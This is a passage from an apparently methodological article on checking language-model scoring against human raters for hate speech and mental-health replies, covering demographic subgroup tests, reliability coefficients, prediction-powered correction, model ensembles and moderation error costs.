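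A model that passes with a mixed panel may not match every group of raters. Omar and colleagues tested models on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test used ratings from everybody, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters. This is weak evidence about Latinx raters in particular, because the failures were narrow and a model tested on 13 groups may fail one by chance.

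Researchers can check target groups in the same way. Calderon and colleagues recommend a separate test for each domain, with one correction for all the comparisons. With 14 target groups and 100 comments about each, people would have to rate 1,400 comments.

### Reliability coefficients and their intervals

A reliability coefficient can look excellent and still be very uncertain. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models rate replies to 1,000 people seeking support. Each person had ten replies, nine from different language models and one from a human. The raters scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including empathy and safety.

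The researchers averaged each rater's scores for each of the nine systems and calculated two versions of the intraclass correlation:

consistency = V_systems / (V_systems + V_error)

absolute agreement = V_systems / (V_systems + V_raters + V_error)

V_systems is the variance that comes from real differences between the systems, V_raters is the variance that comes from one rater being more generous than another, and V_error is the remaining variance. Suppose the experts' averages for the nine systems have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a judge model gives each system exactly 0.6 more than the experts do. Consistency is 1, because the differences between systems are the same in both sets of scores. V_systems is 0.3², or 0.09, V_raters is 0.6²/2, or 0.18, and V_error is 0, so absolute agreement is only 0.09/0.27, or one third.

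The researchers estimated the uncertainty by drawing nine systems at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and recalculating the coefficients. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The table shows four of the 28 combinations of judge and quality.

| Judge and quality | Consistency | 95% interval | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
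|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, informativeness | 0.92 | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, empathy | 0.91 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 0.47 | +0.64 |
| GPT-4o, guidance | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.98 | 0.48 | +0.77 |
| o4-mini, safety | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.70 | 0.12 | +0.25 |

Claude's consistency is almost the same for informativeness and empathy, but the interval for empathy runs from poor to excellent. Badawi and colleagues base their reliability labels on the width of the interval, so GPT-4o counts as reliable on guidance even though it scored replies more than three quarters of a point too high. For a moderator who uses a fixed cut-off, that error would matter more than the interval's width.

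The experts gave all nine systems average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, so the systems differed little. A small V_systems lowers both coefficients, so the low figure for safety doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was bad at recognising unsafe replies.

Even the best result in the table applies only to averages over many replies. Claude's average squared error on informativeness was 0.83, so its score for a single reply typically differed from the experts' by about 0.9 points. Similarly, a model in a hate speech study could correctly rank 14 target groups by how hostile the comments about them are and still score many individual comments wrongly. With only 14 groups, the study's coefficient would also have a wide interval.

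All these methods treat the human rating as the single right answer, but many statements have several reasonable ratings. Two people might both think that "People who stammer should leave public speaking to others" could be a 3 or a 4, but give different scores because the form allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. That figure comes from evaluations of AI output and may not apply to hostility scores. Still, asking raters to mark every score they would accept would show which disagreements with the model matter.

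### Correcting an average with a small human sample

A model that fails these tests can still help estimate an average, because researchers can measure its error with a small sample of human scores. One family of methods for doing this is called prediction-powered inference, a name that Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023.

Suppose a model rates 10,000 statements for hostility and its average is 3.2. People also rate a random 200 of them. On those 200, the people's average is 3.5 and the model's is 3.1, so the model scores 0.4 too low. The corrected average adds this gap to the model's overall result:

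3.2 + (3.5 − 3.1) = 3.6

The answer isn't simply the people's 3.5 because the model's scores suggest that the 200 statements were slightly milder than the full collection.

The method is more precise than the 200 human ratings alone if the gap between human and model scores varies less across statements than the human ratings do. Suppose the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the model's scores 1.0 and the gaps 0.6. The average of the human ratings alone then has a standard error of 1.2/√200, or 0.085, while the corrected average has a standard error of √(0.6²/200 + 1.0²/10,000), or about 0.044. Without the model, people would have to rate about 760 statements to get the same precision.

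If the model's scores are nearly unrelated to people's, the gaps between the two vary more than the human ratings do, and this simple correction makes the estimate worse. Multiplying both of the model's averages by the same number below 1 limits how much worse the estimate gets.

The sample also has to be random, or the researcher has to account for how it was drawn. This matters when estimating how common hate speech is. At the 0.29% rate that Tonneau and colleagues found, 200 random tweets would contain fewer than one hateful tweet on average. A better sample would include more of the tweets with high model scores and give each of them less weight in the average.

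### Why each group needs its own sample

The corrected overall average of 3.6 can be right even if the average for every group is wrong. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 statements are about people with a criminal record, and the model scores them 2 points too low but makes no error on the other 8,000. The model's overall average is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points too low, which is the gap in the example. If the researcher adds 0.4 to every group's average, the average for people with a criminal record is still 1.6 too low, and the averages for the other groups are now 0.4 too high.

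The remedy is to calculate the average gap between model and human scores separately for each group, which requires enough human ratings for each. A random sample of 200 statements would include about 40 about a group that makes up 20% of the collection, but only about four about a group that makes up 2%. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the average is 0.3 with four statements. Having people rate 100 statements about each group reduces it to 0.06.

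Even a separate correction for each group fixes only that group's average. It adds the same amount to every score in the group, so if the model misses coded insults but overrates swearing, the comments stay in the wrong order. The corrected average also depends on who is on the panel, because the correction moves it towards that panel's view.

### Using several models together

Averaging several models seems an obvious substitute for a panel. How much it helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If each of m models has the same error variance, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is:

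single model's variance × (r + (1 − r)/m)

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging three models' scores cuts the error variance to a third of a single model's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reported a correlation of r = 0.77 for forecasts. At that correlation, averaging three models cuts the variance only to 85%, and adding more models could not bring it below 77%.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

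Choosing models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case in which a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models also share more of their errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may make a panel less diverse.

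These studies used questions with right answers. For ratings, some evidence favours panels of models. In StereoTales, the average of 23 models matched people better than any single model did. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. But Calderon and colleagues found that combining models did not improve on a single model with a few examples in its prompt.

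Averaging models' scores helps most when some models are too lenient and others too strict. The nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study all erred in the same direction on hate speech, so their average threshold was further from the human level than GPT-5.4's. A researcher who already had human ratings would do better to use GPT-5.4 alone.

Disagreement between models is a useful sign that a person should look at a comment. But a moderator who sends only the disputed comments to people will miss the errors that all the models make, so the human sample should include some comments on which the models agreed.

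### Two kinds of moderation mistake

A moderation system can remove harmless speech about a group or leave hostile speech up. If p is the probability that a comment is hostile, removing it makes sense when the expected cost of leaving it up is higher than the expected cost of removing it:

p × cost of leaving hostile speech up > (1 − p) × cost of removing harmless speech

If leaving a hostile comment up is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove any comment whose probability of being hostile is above 0.2. If removing a harmless comment is four times as bad, the cut-off is 0.8. A model's stated probabilities are often overconfident, so a platform should use human-rated comments to check how many of those just above the cut-off are hostile.

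Hostile comments are usually rare, so a system that over-flags can remove more harmless comments than hostile ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments are hostile. One system catches 180 of them and wrongly removes 600 harmless comments, while another catches 140 and wrongly removes 100. The first leaves up 40 fewer hostile comments but wrongly removes 500 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if missing one hostile comment is worse than wrongly removing 12.5 harmless ones. That might be true of threats but is hard to believe of mild insults, so it makes little sense to use the same cut-off for both.

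Wrongly removing comments and leaving attacks up often hurt the same people, who lose their own posts and have to read the attacks. A strict cut-off for a vulnerable group therefore isn't automatically safer. A platform can restore a wrongly removed comment after an appeal, though not every author will appeal. Users can report an attack only after somebody has seen it.

Unless the researcher adjusts it, the standard test for replacing a human panel with a model counts a missed threat and a wrongly flagged joke as equally bad. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors on hateful comments and, when mistakes are serious, requiring the model to beat more than half of the panel.

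### What model scoring saves

There are strong practical reasons to use model scores. The experts in the mental health study spent roughly 80 to 170 hours rating 1,000 conversations. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would take a team of experts years, while a model could rate them quickly and at a small fraction of the cost.

Model scoring also spares people from reading abuse. If three people rated each of 10,000 comments, the panel would read abusive material up to 30,000 times. Rating only 100 comments about each of 14 groups would reduce that to at most 4,200. The reduction matters most for raters from the groups under attack, because a panel needs their judgement and the comments insult them.

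Researchers need to check model scores against human ratings more than once, because a pass applies only to one model with one prompt, for one question and one kind of text, and companies replace models within months. Probability-weighted scores or a check on a second scale can remove some errors beforehand, but only a comparison with human ratings can show whether a new model has the old one's faults. Researchers can reuse the same human-rated sample to test each new model if they keep it private, since a developer could otherwise include the ratings in a model's training data. They also need to add newly rated comments from time to time, as insults and coded language change.
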